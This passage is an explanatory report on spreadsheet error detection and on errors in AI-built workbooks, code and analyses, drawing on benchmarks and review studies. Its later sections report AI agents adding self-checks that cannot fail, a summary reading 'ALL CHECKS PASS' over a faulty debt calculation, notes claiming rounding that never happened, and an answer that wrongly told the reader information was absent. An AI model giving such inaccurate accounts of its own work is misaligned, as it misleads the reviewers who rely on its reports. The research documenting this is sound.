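A builder can also put a test into the spreadsheet itself. Suppose the contractor lists the labour and material costs of 20 jobs, with a total for each job and for each column. The 20 job totals should add up to the same figure as the two column totals. They won't if one column's sum leaves out the last row, or if somebody has typed a number over a job's total.

*An Insight into Spreadsheet User Behaviour* (2011) describes this check, known as cross-footing, as simple and effective, but gives no figures on how many errors it finds. If the contractor leaves out a whole job, the check misses it, because both totals fall by the same amount and still agree. To find it, someone has to compare the total with a figure from outside the spreadsheet, such as the payroll records or the number of signed contracts.

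### Why long calculations need many tests

The 18-cell Wall Task sheet has 11 inputs. Trying every combination of a low, a typical and a high value would take 177,147 (3^11) tests. Testing the sheet in blocks reduces this to 513. Labour cost depends on five inputs, which gives 243 combinations, and volume depends on three, which gives 27. The bids depend on labour cost, volume, two prices and the profit margin, which gives another 243. Aurigemma and Panko point out that spreadsheets lack the good facilities programming languages have for testing parts of a program separately.

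A tester can also change one input at a time and see which results change. This takes only 11 tests after the first, and it exposes many formulas that refer to the wrong input. But some errors appear only when two inputs change together. Suppose the contractor pays overtime to anyone who works more than 40 hours on a job, and the overtime formula is wrong. Extending the job from three days to five brings each worker to 40 hours. Lengthening the working day to ten hours instead brings them to 30. Neither change alone triggers the faulty formula, but making both does, because each worker then works 50 hours.

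An error can also leave the final figure unchanged. If the last cell shows the cheaper of the two bids, a mistake that makes lava rock too expensive will not affect that cell when the other bid should be lower anyway. Only a test in which lava rock should be cheaper, or one that checks the two bids separately, can expose the mistake.

### What You See Is What You Test

Gregg Rothermel, Margaret Burnett and colleagues developed a method called "What You See Is What You Test" to show people which parts of a spreadsheet they have not tested. The user enters inputs, looks at a cell and marks the value if it is correct. The software then records which links between cells the test has covered. A link connects a cell that sets a value to a formula that uses it. For example, one link connects the benefit rate in B6 to the labour cost formula in B7.

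*Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) summarises an experiment that compared people using this method with people who tested however they liked. The second group ran redundant tests, which covered only links they had already tested, so the method evidently helps people avoid wasted tests.

Tests with high coverage can still miss errors, because the software relies on the user to recognise a correct value. Someone who accepts 24 labour hours on the sheet that has no crew size will mark B4 as correct, and the software will count its links as tested. Two later tools, Help Me Test and AutoTest, choose the inputs automatically. AutoTest is faster and covers more links, but the user still has to judge the results.

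*Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016) describes a method that makes this judgement more independent. The user first works out the expected values outside the spreadsheet, and the software then compares them with the spreadsheet's results. This guards against accepting a number just because it is on the screen, but it covers only the cases somebody has worked out. None of this research gives a detection rate that can be compared with the 60% for people who read spreadsheets.

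### Building the model twice

In an independent rebuild, a second person builds the model from the same instructions without looking at the original, and the two builders compare results. Aurigemma and Panko note that this may be the only way to get correct answers from a complex spreadsheet.

Independent rebuilding is well suited to finding omissions because the second builder starts from the task rather than the existing spreadsheet. A reader can check cell B4 without thinking about the crew, but a second builder has to decide how to calculate labour hours. Rebuilding can also expose wrong logic, since a second builder who knows that the profit margin applies to labour will arrive at a different bid.

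Panko's 1996 Wall Task experiment gives a rough idea of how well independent rebuilding might work. If each omission was in a different spreadsheet, 11 of the 72 students (15%) left out the crew size. When one randomly chosen student has left it out, there is an 85% chance that a second has not and that their bids will differ. Comparing the two bids would therefore usually reveal this error, which reviewers often miss.

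A result is more trustworthy when two builders agree on it. In that experiment, 62.5% of the spreadsheets were right, so two students working independently would both be right 39% of the time. They would both forget the crew about 2% of the time. If no other error led two people to the same wrong bid, about 94% of the matching pairs would be right. Some other errors probably would, so 94% is an upper estimate. About 60% of pairs would include at least one wrong spreadsheet, so the builders would also spend a lot of time tracing differences.

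A rebuild catches far fewer errors when most people misread the instructions in the same way. If 60% of builders misread an instruction the same way, a second builder would repeat the first one's mistake 60% of the time. Builders who share an office may be even more likely than random students to make the same mistake, because they have had the same training, use the same templates and can ask each other what an instruction means. A rebuild also can't expose an error in the instructions or in data that both builders use, and it won't reveal a hard-coded value if the current results agree.

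There is little direct evidence from working spreadsheets. The two rebuilt spreadsheets mentioned earlier had about twice the cell error rate that inspectors found at NYNEX, but with so few spreadsheets the difference may have nothing to do with the method.

Rebuilding a model may take nearly as long as building it did, and comparing the two versions takes extra time. Thorough inspection also takes many hours. Aurigemma and Panko report that, in their experience, commercial inspections took about 50 hours per person with teams of three to five, or 150 to 250 hours in total. Rebuilding a model that took one person two weeks to build could therefore take fewer hours than inspecting it. A firm can also rebuild only the calculation behind its most important figure.

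### The Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet

The error in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet came to light when a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, tried and failed to reproduce their results. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), Herndon repeatedly failed to get the published figures. His professor, Robert Pollin, assumed at first that Herndon had to be wrong, and took about a month to be persuaded. Pollin's initial disbelief was close to a Cassandra error, as defined earlier.

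Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, explain that the public data had not been enough to reproduce the results because Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their sources online, but not the exact series, years and methods they had used. Nobody outside the original team seems to have checked the working spreadsheet before Reinhart and Rogoff sent it to Herndon and colleagues in April 2013. By then the original paper had appeared in more than 500 Google Scholar search results, and a US budget plan had relied on it.

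The spreadsheet calculated averages over rows 30 to 44 when the data ran to row 49. This left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. For years with debt above 90% of GDP, the published average growth rate was −0.1%, while Herndon and colleagues calculated 2.2%. The row error explains only part of the gap:

| What Herndon and colleagues applied to the full data | Average growth with debt above 90% |
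|---|---|
| No changes | 2.2% |
| Row error only | 1.9% |
| Some early postwar years left out | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Years left out and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying error for New Zealand | −0.1% |

With the early years left out, New Zealand had only one year of high debt, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Equal weighting of countries made that year count as much as 19 years of British data. Correcting the rows alone would have raised the −0.1% by only about 0.3 percentage points, though the World Economic Forum's article attributes the figure to "a basic Excel error".

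Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the row error but defended the weighting. A rebuild reveals both kinds of difference, and the builders then have to separate errors from defensible choices. When Herndon's team failed to reproduce the result, they knew only that something was different, and they needed the original spreadsheet to locate the problem.

A reconciliation total could have caught the row error much earlier. After the deliberate exclusions, the data contained 96 yearly observations with debt above 90% of GDP, but the formulas used only 71, omitting 25 from Belgium. Anyone who compared the two counts would have seen the discrepancy without knowing any economics.

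### Audit software

Audit programs flag cells with features that often accompany errors, such as a formula that differs from its neighbours or a number stored as text. A person then decides whether anything is wrong. Many programs also draw a map of the spreadsheet showing where the pattern of formulas changes.

Early tests of audit software were encouraging. In a 2001 study that Aurigemma and Panko describe, Nixon and O'Hara seeded a company's spreadsheet with 17 errors and tried several programs on it. The two best scored 84% and 80%, better than most human reviewers in the experiments described earlier. But Nixon, who had planted the errors, also ran most of the programs and judged whether they had succeeded. Anderson later tried 11 programs on the 15 seeded errors described earlier. They caught 27% on average, compared with 37% for human reviewers, but did far better than people on a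 few errors, such as numbers stored as text.

Aurigemma and Panko suspected that researchers had been seeding the kinds of error that programs are built to find. They therefore tested two programs, Excel's Error Check and Spreadsheet Professional, on the 44 student spreadsheets described earlier, in which human reviewers found 54 of the 97 natural errors. Five students finishing a course on spreadsheet development ran both programs on all 44 spreadsheets.

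The comparison was lenient towards the programs. The five students knew where every error was and only had to decide whether a program had flagged it in a way that would help an inspector. They were told to give the programs the benefit of the doubt. Even so, they recorded only five useful flags out of a possible 970 (97 errors, each judged by five students for two programs).

| | Errors | Found by people | Useful flags from the two programs |
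|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 97 | 54 (56%) | 5 of 970 chances (0.5%) |
| Builder had the wrong idea | 81 | 39 (48%) | 2 of 810 chances (0.25%) |
| Builder carried out the right idea badly | 16 | 11 (69%) | 3 of 160 chances (1.9%) |

The detections in the last two rows add up to 50, not 54. The researchers reported four errors that they could not classify, which may explain the difference, although the two categories already cover all 97 errors.

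The 0.5% slightly understates how well the programs did. One student credited them with all five useful flags, and the other four students credited them with none. The two programs never flagged the same error, so the five flags covered five different errors out of 97, or 5%. This figure is fairer to compare with the 56% because it treats the programs as one reviewer. Even by the most generous student's judgement, people found more than ten times as many errors as the programs.

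The programs probably did badly because most of the errors created no odd pattern in the formulas for them to flag. This happens when a builder misunderstands the task and applies the same wrong formula consistently, or when a row is missing from the whole model. The programs' maps might have helped, but Aurigemma and Panko did not formally test them. The students considered only cells that contained errors, so the study gives no false alarm rate.

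The 50 audits by Powell and colleagues seem to contradict this, but they don't show what share of all the errors present each method caught. Of the errors the auditors found, 43% came from maps, 37% from the programs' automatic tests, and less than a fifth from reading the remaining formulas. The auditors ran the programs first, so reading could be credited only with the errors that remained. Many of the cells they counted as wrong also contained hard-coded values, which software can find easily.

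An audit program is worth running before a person reads the spreadsheet, because it is quick and catches some errors that people tend to miss. A clean result is very weak evidence that the spreadsheet is right. Software companies widely use similar programs, but according to Aurigemma and Panko, they use them only to screen code before fuller testing and inspection.

### The London Whale risk model

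In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in the "London Whale" trades, which the press named after a London trader's nickname. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which held the positions, had recently adopted a new model of *value at risk*, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period under ordinary conditions.

The bank's Model Review Group had reviewed this model and noted that staff ran the calculation by hand in spreadsheets, a process it called "error prone" and "not easily scalable", according to passages from the bank's investigation in ISG's *The spreadsheet and the whale* (2013). The bank approved the model anyway. Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* reports that nobody had properly checked the formulas. The employee who ran the model reported to its creator.

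The bank's investigators found that a formula for measuring how much a rate had changed contained an error. It was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, dividing the one-point change by the average of 2.5% gives a relative change of 40%, while dividing by the sum of 5% gives 20%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula halved every change and made the market look calmer than it was.

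The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also examined the model in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). According to Insider Monkey's summary of that report, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the new model cut the calculated risk by 50% overnight. The bank had changed the method at the same time, so the division error may not explain the whole drop, and the match between the drop and the error's expected effect may be a coincidence.

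Somebody in another part of the bank noticed an error in the risk calculation, according to Project Finance International. Staff seem to have treated an early mistake as a one-off, and the division error came to light only when the bank found further errors.

Audit software would probably have missed the wrong division, because a formula that divides by a sum is normal. A reader could catch it only by knowing that the modeller had intended an average. A known-answer test would have been easy, since anyone can work out the relative change from 2% to 3% by hand. The old model also provided a partial check. The two models were not supposed to agree exactly, but a difference of half was large enough to justify checking each formula before anyone relied on the lower figure.

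### The Aqua Book

The British government wrote rules for checking models after errors contributed to the 2012 collapse of a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance* examined how departments checked their most important models, and a working group then produced the Aqua Book in 2015. The Government Analysis Function published the current edition, *The AQuA Book*, in 2025.

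Its central requirement is that the person who checks an analysis, the *assurer*, must never be the analyst who produced it, even when the work is quick or simple. The assurer must review the checks the analyst has already made, carry out any others that seem appropriate and report errors to the analyst. Before anyone uses the analysis, the assurer should also confirm to a senior official, the *approver*, that the work has been properly scoped, carried out, checked and documented.

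The checks cover *verification*, which establishes whether the analysis meets its specification, and *validation*, which establishes whether it suits its intended use. A correct spreadsheet for the wrong wall would pass verification but fail validation. The amount of checking depends on the complexity of the work and the harm an error could do, and risky, complex analyses may need external review. For "black box" models, including AI, the guidance puts more weight on the design and on checks of the outputs by subject experts.

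The book leaves most of the method to the assurer. It mentions testing and comparison with independent sources, but does not require an independent rebuild or a reading of every formula, and it sets no reading speed. Because the assurer starts from the analyst's own checks, the review may confirm that somebody did those checks but not find the errors those checks missed.

No published figures show whether the book has reduced errors. In 2015, HM Treasury expected systematic quality assurance to soon become the norm across government. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) described progress in every department but found that the assurer usually worked in the same team as the analyst. The auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models at one department. Nobody had independently verified either model. The department corrected both errors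 before it published its accounts. The office's guide *Quality assurance of models* (2023) still refers to significant weaknesses.

Those findings concern the first edition. They also suggest that departments often did not follow the book, which makes it hard to judge how well its rules work when followed. The 2025 edition mentions a more recent failure, in which the Department for Education's checks missed an error in the school funding allocations for 2024–25.

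Departments could fairly easily measure how well their assurers detect errors. The energy department already trains assurers on a model with deliberately planted errors, so it could record what share of those errors they find and how many correct cells they report as wrong.

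## Errors in spreadsheets, code and analyses built by AI

People built almost all the spreadsheets and programs described so far. AI *agents*, systems that work through a task in many steps and can write files and run code, now build the same things from written instructions. When the best agents of late 2026 get a number wrong, the cause is usually a misread instruction or poor professional judgement, and the rest of the workbook looks finished. Nobody seems to have measured the agents' error rate per formula, because researchers score whole workbooks or answers.

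### Scores on financial modelling tasks

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 18 agents on building complete financial workbooks. The tasks came from two modelling competitions and a training course. In one task, the agent reads about a fictional company, Macrohard, builds its linked financial statements and calculates the return from buying the company and holding it for ten years.

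An AI judge scores each workbook out of 100 for accuracy, formulas and format. The formula criteria cover hard-coded values and whether a manager could follow the logic, while the format criteria include alignment and colour. The judge agreed with human experts on 92% of 408 verdicts.

On easy tasks, which don't require deep financial expertise, the best agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, which averaged 92.4. On medium-hard tasks, which a recent graduate couldn't do without help from an experienced modeller, the best was OpenAI's Codex, with 72.6. These scores measure quality, and a workbook with perfect figures can lose points for its colours, so 92.4 doesn't mean that 7.6% of the formulas were wrong.

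### Right numbers in faulty workbooks

Two of the workbooks had correct results and would have passed any check that only compared numbers.

In the first, the agent had to add up a company's earnings over the twelve months ending in each quarter, but it used a range of quarters that was off by one. If such a range starts one quarter too early, it drops the newest quarter and adds the one from a year earlier, so the total changes only by the difference between those two. Here the quarterly values were so close that the answer matched the expected one by coincidence, as with the Wall Task formula that multiplies by the wall's thickness instead of the crew size.

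The second task was a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows. The agent calculated the results outside the workbook and pasted them in as hard-coded values instead of using formulas. The values were correct, but a reviewer can only check them by calculating them again.

Yen and colleagues found pasted values instead of formulas most often in spreadsheets from ChatGPT Pro and from the versions of Claude and ChatGPT that work inside Excel. The pasted values were usually right. In a later test by many of the same researchers, agents generally built working formulas, so the problem may now be less common.

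### Why newer agents get answers wrong

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 new tasks for that later test, *MBABench-2.0*, and estimated that the longest would take an experienced modeller 33 hours. They tested agents based on eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Each workbook must contain answers to a list of questions, and an attempt counts as inaccurate if even one answer is wrong, missing or typed in.

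The top agents had little trouble with easy tasks. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, the best agent got every answer right 59% of the time, and on the 20 hardest tasks it did so 45% of the time.

The benchmark also has a stricter pass mark, which the best agent reached on only 16% of tasks. That figure is a poor measure of errors, because a workbook can also fail for breaking too many conventions, such as showing negative numbers in parentheses. The score out of 100 is also a poor measure, because a wrong answer lowers it by only about ten points and an agent that returned the starting file unchanged would get about 50.

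The researchers looked for the cause of every inaccurate attempt:

| Cause | Share of inaccurate attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Repaid debt only from cash, leaving an agreed credit line unused |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Left every answer cell blank |
| Faulty implementation | 11% | Modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
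| No sense check | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product grow past 100% |

The better agents made a different mix of errors. Among the Claude and GPT agents, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the inaccurate attempts, and errors in building or delivering the model caused 13%. For the other agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. Reviewers of a leading agent's work will therefore see few blank answers or broken formulas, and their time is better spent checking whether the model answers the right question.

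In one task, agents had to model a company's finances day by day for ten years and answer 130 questions. One question asked how much cash had come in from shareholders. The correct answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents gave the balance of shareholders' capital, 933.6 million. A reviewer who traced that figure through the workbook could find every formula correct and still miss the error unless they reread the question.

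Only one agent, running Fable 5.1, answered all 130 questions correctly. Its workbook still scored below the pass mark because the agent had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and the workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially.

### Built-in checks that cannot fail

Nearly every agent adds a sheet of checks to its workbook, with a summary cell that reads "OK" or "FAIL". These checks are good practice, but Poeltl and colleagues found two common faults in them.

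Some checks in AI-built workbooks can't fail. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. Most agents compared their results only with figures from the same workbook, which can show that the arithmetic is consistent but not that a valuation is plausible. Fable 5.1 was more likely than the others to compare its results with outside benchmarks.

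Other checks break without anyone noticing. The summary cell often counts the cells containing "FAIL" and shows "OK" if there are none, so it misses broken checks, whose cells show an error code such as #VALUE! instead. The researchers found this fault in dozens of workbooks. In a separate case, a summary made by Claude Opus 5 showed "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt calculation contained errors.

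A reviewer can test a check by introducing an error on purpose. If typing a wrong number into a balance doesn't change the summary to "FAIL", the check doesn't work.

### Omissions in written answers

Agents also write analyses of existing spreadsheets. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested this with 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each about one workbook or data file. The agent replies in text, so the results measure how well it reads files, not how well it builds them.

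An attempt passes only if it meets all of a task's criteria, which average about 11 per task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%, and the median across 20 configurations was 19.3%. These results overstate how often AI answers fail in ordinary use, because the professionals started with work that AI models had already failed at.

A strict pass rate also makes individual mistakes look more common than they are. If an agent had a 92% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria, independently of the others, it would meet all 11 only 40% of the time.

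Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was asked which tenancies in a property portfolio had discounts ending or break clauses that someone could use. It listed six tenancies, all correctly, but left out three that qualified only through a break clause. The workbook recorded those clauses on a separate tab called BreakClauses, and a filter also hid one of the three tenancies from view. A reviewer who checked the six listed tenancies against the workbook would find no mistakes. To find the missing three, the reviewer would have to go back to the request and search the workbook for each condition separately.

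GPT-6 Astra made a similar omission when asked for the codes that a medical database uses for housebound patients. It gave three of the eight, each with the right value. In another task, it recommended two products as ready and said the workbook didn't identify who was handling a pending certification. Another tab contained that information and showed that only one product was cleared. This error is worse than a plain omission because the answer gives the reader a reason not to look for the missing information.

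Garre and colleagues examined only four failures closely. All four left out evidence that was in the file, but this doesn't show how common omissions are among the other failures.

### The Wall Task

Grossman and colleagues gave the Wall Task to Excel AI, an add-on to ChatGPT, and got four spreadsheets. Excel AI ran on GPT-4o, a much older model than those in the tests above, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

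On the first attempt, the researchers told the tool to use formulas. It produced a table with both bids correct but no formulas, then offered to make the table "dynamic". When they accepted, it built a nearly perfect model. On the second attempt, they gave it only the problem. It again produced correct bids without formulas and made the same offer, but this time the result was a damaged file that Excel had to repair. Some of the formulas in it were right, some were wrong and others were missing.

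The two attempts used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. But the tool also produced different spreadsheets when the researchers repeated the exact same prompt, about a man who buys apples every day for a month. So one good result is weak evidence that the next will be good.

One of the apple spreadsheets contains an error that is easy to miss. The tool generated a made-up price and quantity for each day and entered the correct daily costs, but as typed numbers rather than formulas. It then added a column that multiplied each cost by the quantity again, and used that column for the total. The sheet shows total spending of about $1,352, but the daily costs add up to $160. Grossman and colleagues noticed the useless column, yet they describe the spreadsheet as accurate in a narrow sense and don't mention that its total is wrong.

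The researchers call the difficulty of trusting a spreadsheet that someone else supplied the "problem of confidence". It is the same whether the spreadsheet comes from a colleague, a student or an AI tool. Anyone can display the formulas and check that they exist, that the inputs have their own cells and that the labels make sense. Accuracy is much harder to confirm because there are no known right answers to check against, which is called the oracle problem. The researchers could judge the Wall Task quickly only because they already had the solution.

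### Bugs in AI-written code

There is more research on AI-written code, but much of it is about older models. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies published up to June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out. Of these studies, 83% reported functional bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing, and 48% reported syntax errors, which usually stop it from running. These are shares of studies, not of bugs, so they don't show which kind is most common.

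Most of the categories also occur in code that people write. The main exception is *hallucination*, in which a model uses a function or library that doesn't exist. A call to an invented function usually fails when it runs, so it is easier to find than a wrong calculation.

Whether AI-written code has more bugs than human code depends on what researchers count. CodeRabbit, which sells code review software and so has an interest in the result, reported in *Our new report* (2025) that AI code creates 1.7 times as many problems. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, the company used automated tools to examine 470 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. It found an average of 10.83 issues in those with an AI co-author and 6.45 in the rest.

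That comparison is of issues per request, not per line. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared small samples of changes by people and by an agent called OpenHands. The agent's changes typically added 52 lines, and the people's added 28. If CodeRabbit's AI requests were longer by the same factor, they had slightly fewer issues per line than the human ones, but a reviewer would still have more issues to find in each request.

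The same research contains evidence in favour of AI code. When people fixed a bug in a file, an agent had made the previous change to that file less often than the agent's share of all changes would predict. For Claude Code, this happened a third as often as predicted. But the last change before a fix didn't necessarily cause the bug, and the measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves.

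Which agent writes the code may matter as much as whether an agent or a person writes it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and from people working on the same projects. On several measures of quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from each other than from the people.

Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists a score of 95% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that uses tests to mark the solutions. On FrontierCode, which measures whether code is ready to add to a project, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.4%. The models and tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much working code is unacceptable, but it is a reason not to treat a test score as a measure of quality.

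### Comparing AI errors with human errors

None of these benchmarks gives a cell error rate that we could compare with the 3.9% average for people in laboratory studies. To calculate one, researchers would have to trace each wrong answer back to the cell where the error began.

The best agent's result of 59% is compatible with a low error rate per formula. If a workbook had 100 distinct formulas and errors were independent, an error rate of about 0.5% would leave 59% of workbooks correct. With 500 distinct formulas, the rate would be about 0.1%. At a 1% error rate, which is at the low end for people, only 37% of workbooks with 100 formulas would be correct. This calculation doesn't prove that agents are more accurate than people, because the number of distinct formulas is unknown, one misreading can affect many cells, and the questions don't expose every error. Poeltl and colleagues also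 chose not to test human modellers, because they thought the result would depend too much on who took part and how much time they had.

AI also makes errors when it writes code. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a program written entirely by AI and found that 15 of 105 rounds of code writing (14.3%) introduced an error. The AI corrected all 15 before saving the change to the project's record. Four of the errors were in the program itself, and the others concerned its tests. Those four make up 3.8% of the rounds, which is close to Panko's 3.9%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because Panko's is per cell. The researchers knew of no comparable figure for people, whose early mistakes usually leave no record.

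The mix of errors is easier to compare. In Aurigemma and Panko's student spreadsheets, 81 of the 97 natural errors (84%) arose because the builder had the wrong idea, and the rest came from carrying out the right idea badly. The share of wrong-idea errors was almost the same for Claude and GPT agents, at 85%. This may be a coincidence, since one study counted errors in small student spreadsheets and the other classified failed attempts at large financial models. Still, it suggests that the leading agents' errors are mostly the type Aurigemma and Panko's reviewers found harder to catch.

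*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) used automatic checkers to compare programs written by humans with those written by three AI models. In Python, more than 56% of the problems flagged in human code concerned interfaces, the points where parts of a program connect. DeepSeek and Qwen had more problems with the structure of the code, such as reusing a name that already had a meaning elsewhere. In total, the checkers flagged more problems in human code than in ChatGPT's or DeepSeek's, but fewer than in Qwen's. Many of these problems are matters of style, and a program can have hundreds of them and still give the right answer.

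### What changes for a reviewer

Untidy work used to be a useful warning of errors, but it is much less useful with AI-built workbooks, because agents deliver complete, well-organised files even on the hardest tasks, where more of the answers are wrong. These files routinely include cover pages, clear labels and a sheet of checks.

The files can also be huge. For a bond with 40 payments, GPT-6 in ChatGPT Pro built tens of thousands of formulas. Fable 5.1 got one hard task right using nested formulas across roughly 150,000 cells. Many of these formulas are copies, but somebody has to confirm that. Agents also work much faster than people, so an office can produce more workbooks than it has time to inspect.

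Finally, when AI builds a spreadsheet, no human author remembers why it was built that way. In the impact study, Powell's team relied on the developers to tell them which suspicious formulas were errors. A reviewer can ask an AI system to explain a formula, but it may produce a plausible reason on the spot instead of the original one.

Written notes can fill part of this gap. In some products, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra cite a source for nearly every input and mark their own assumptions. Claude's Excel version explains fewer of its formulas. The notes can also be wrong. The figures in one sheet were labeled as rounded to the cent, but none of the 12,483 formulas under the label rounded anything.

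The person who wrote the instructions is still available and knows what the model was supposed to do. Misread instructions cause more inaccurate workbooks than anything else, so that person should at least compare the questions with the answers, even if somebody else reads the formulas.

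## How well people review AI-built work

Few experiments have tested whether people find the errors in AI-built work, and hardly any report a detection rate comparable to the 60% for people reviewing other people's spreadsheets. In the most direct test, business professionals missed serious flaws even though the researchers had warned them to expect mistakes and offered a bonus for finding them. Telling reviewers that AI produced the work seems to have little effect on whether they accept its errors, although the evidence covers only code.

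### Not checking and not finding

A reviewer can miss an error by accepting work they were able to check but didn't, which is *over-reliance*, or by checking the work and not finding the error. Suppose an AI system builds the Wall Task sheet and leaves out the crew size. One contractor glances at the tidy sheet and sends the customer the brick bid. Another reads every formula, confirms that three times eight is 24, and sends the same bid without noticing the omission.

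The two failures need different remedies. A warning or a rule about signing off may help the first contractor, but the second needs another way of checking, such as working out the bid by hand. Researchers often can't tell which failure they are seeing, because both result in an error that nobody reported.

The best evidence that people don't check AI-built work comes from software projects, which record who reviewed each pull request. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, and for the most automated group, which the paper calls "fleet operators", it was below 30%.

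Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests made with AI and to 46% for the rest. The code may have needed fewer comments, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean reviewers took less care. When an AI pull request had no formal review, the person who submitted it may still have read the agent's work first. But a second person looked at AI-written code less often than at other code.

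When people comment on AI-written code, they seem to discuss it slightly more than human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments about AI-written code. But each of these conversations began with a comment, so the figure leaves out code that nobody discussed.

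### Business users and AI-written analyses

For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten professionals in marketing, sales and business development who had never worked in programming or data science. Each read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional TV company. Virk and Liu tried to discourage over-reliance, so that the flaws participants missed would mainly reflect their ability to find them.

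Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote the analyses. Participants saw a description of each method and its results, but not the code. The researchers corrected any description that didn't match the code. A highlighted note warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before they listed its shortcomings. They earned $8, and the best three received another $6.

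Participants didn't consistently find any of the flaws. All ten missed some that Virk and Liu call "safety-critical", meaning they could lead directly to a bad decision.

Participants needed no technical knowledge to spot many of the flaws. When the AI looked for the factors that would together maximise sales, it treated a competitor's online advertising as something the company could adjust. When it explained sudden peaks in sales, it ignored holidays, and most participants missed this even though they worked in marketing or sales.

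In another analysis, the AI measured a sales forecast's accuracy by its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and actual sales. The result, about 134 million, is hard to interpret. Its square root gives a typical gap of about 11,600, but a reader also needs to know how large sales usually are to judge whether that gap is big. The AI also tested the forecast on only 20% of the data, or five to six weeks. One marketing associate saw no "obvious deficiencies" in the method.

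Some of the flaws are debatable. Nobody objected when the AI kept every factor, such as advertising spending, within its past range. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because a company can spend more than it ever has. But the task asked for "reasonable ranges", and forecasts are less reliable outside the data they are based on.

As with human-built spreadsheets, people noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. When the AI had to suggest new variables for predicting sales, no participant named one it should have added. Participants also raised false alarms, such as a manager's complaint that the AI should have used more data to test a model than to build it.

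Virk and Liu report that participants identified 79 flaws, 72.2% of which involved technical content, but their percentages fit a total of 54 better. This may be because participants reported 54 different flaws a total of 79 times, in which case an average of only 1.5 people out of ten noticed each one.

### Separate steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlooked the AI's decisions because the decisions were hard to spot in paragraphs or because readers couldn't think of alternatives. They tested both ideas on another 18 professionals, using newly generated analyses. Each person read four analyses divided into separate steps and four that also listed two alternatives for each decision.

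The clearest effect was in a pricing task. The AI had to work out how much the company's sales could rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000.

| How participants saw the analysis | Noticed that the AI had tested only one price |
|---|---|
| In paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| In separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| In separate steps, with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Separate steps probably made the single price easier to see. The alternatives may then have drawn attention away from it, because most were technical, which two participants complained about. But the groups had only nine people each, and if the alternatives made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 8 of 9 and 4 of 9 would still occur by chance about 13% of the time. The single price was also the only flaw that people found substantially more often when the analysis had separate steps.

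Alternatives seemed to help with other tasks. In four of the eight tasks, participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though usually not the ones the alternatives hinted at. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing other options made people think harder, but they call this early evidence.

The two surveys show how well people without data training can judge a written description of an analysis. In an office, the same people could open the data, draw a chart or recalculate a figure. Some participants asked for charts. Llama 3.1 is also much older than the agents described in the previous section. Neither survey included analyses written by people, so the results don't show that AI-written ones are harder to check.

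The warnings and the bonus also didn't completely separate the two failures. Virk and Liu thought some participants lacked the interest to engage with the methods, and a person can restate a method without examining it.

### Checking a spreadsheet while the agent builds it

An agent could also show its work before the spreadsheet is finished. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas or makes a choice that affects later steps. A side panel shows the formula, the cells involved and an explanation, and the user can ask a question or correct that step before the agent continues.

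Sixteen people, 12 of them graduate students, did one task with PISTA and another with a baseline version that did all the work without pausing and then summarised it. Each task had five requirements, such as a formula that looked up the prices of several products and added up the cost.

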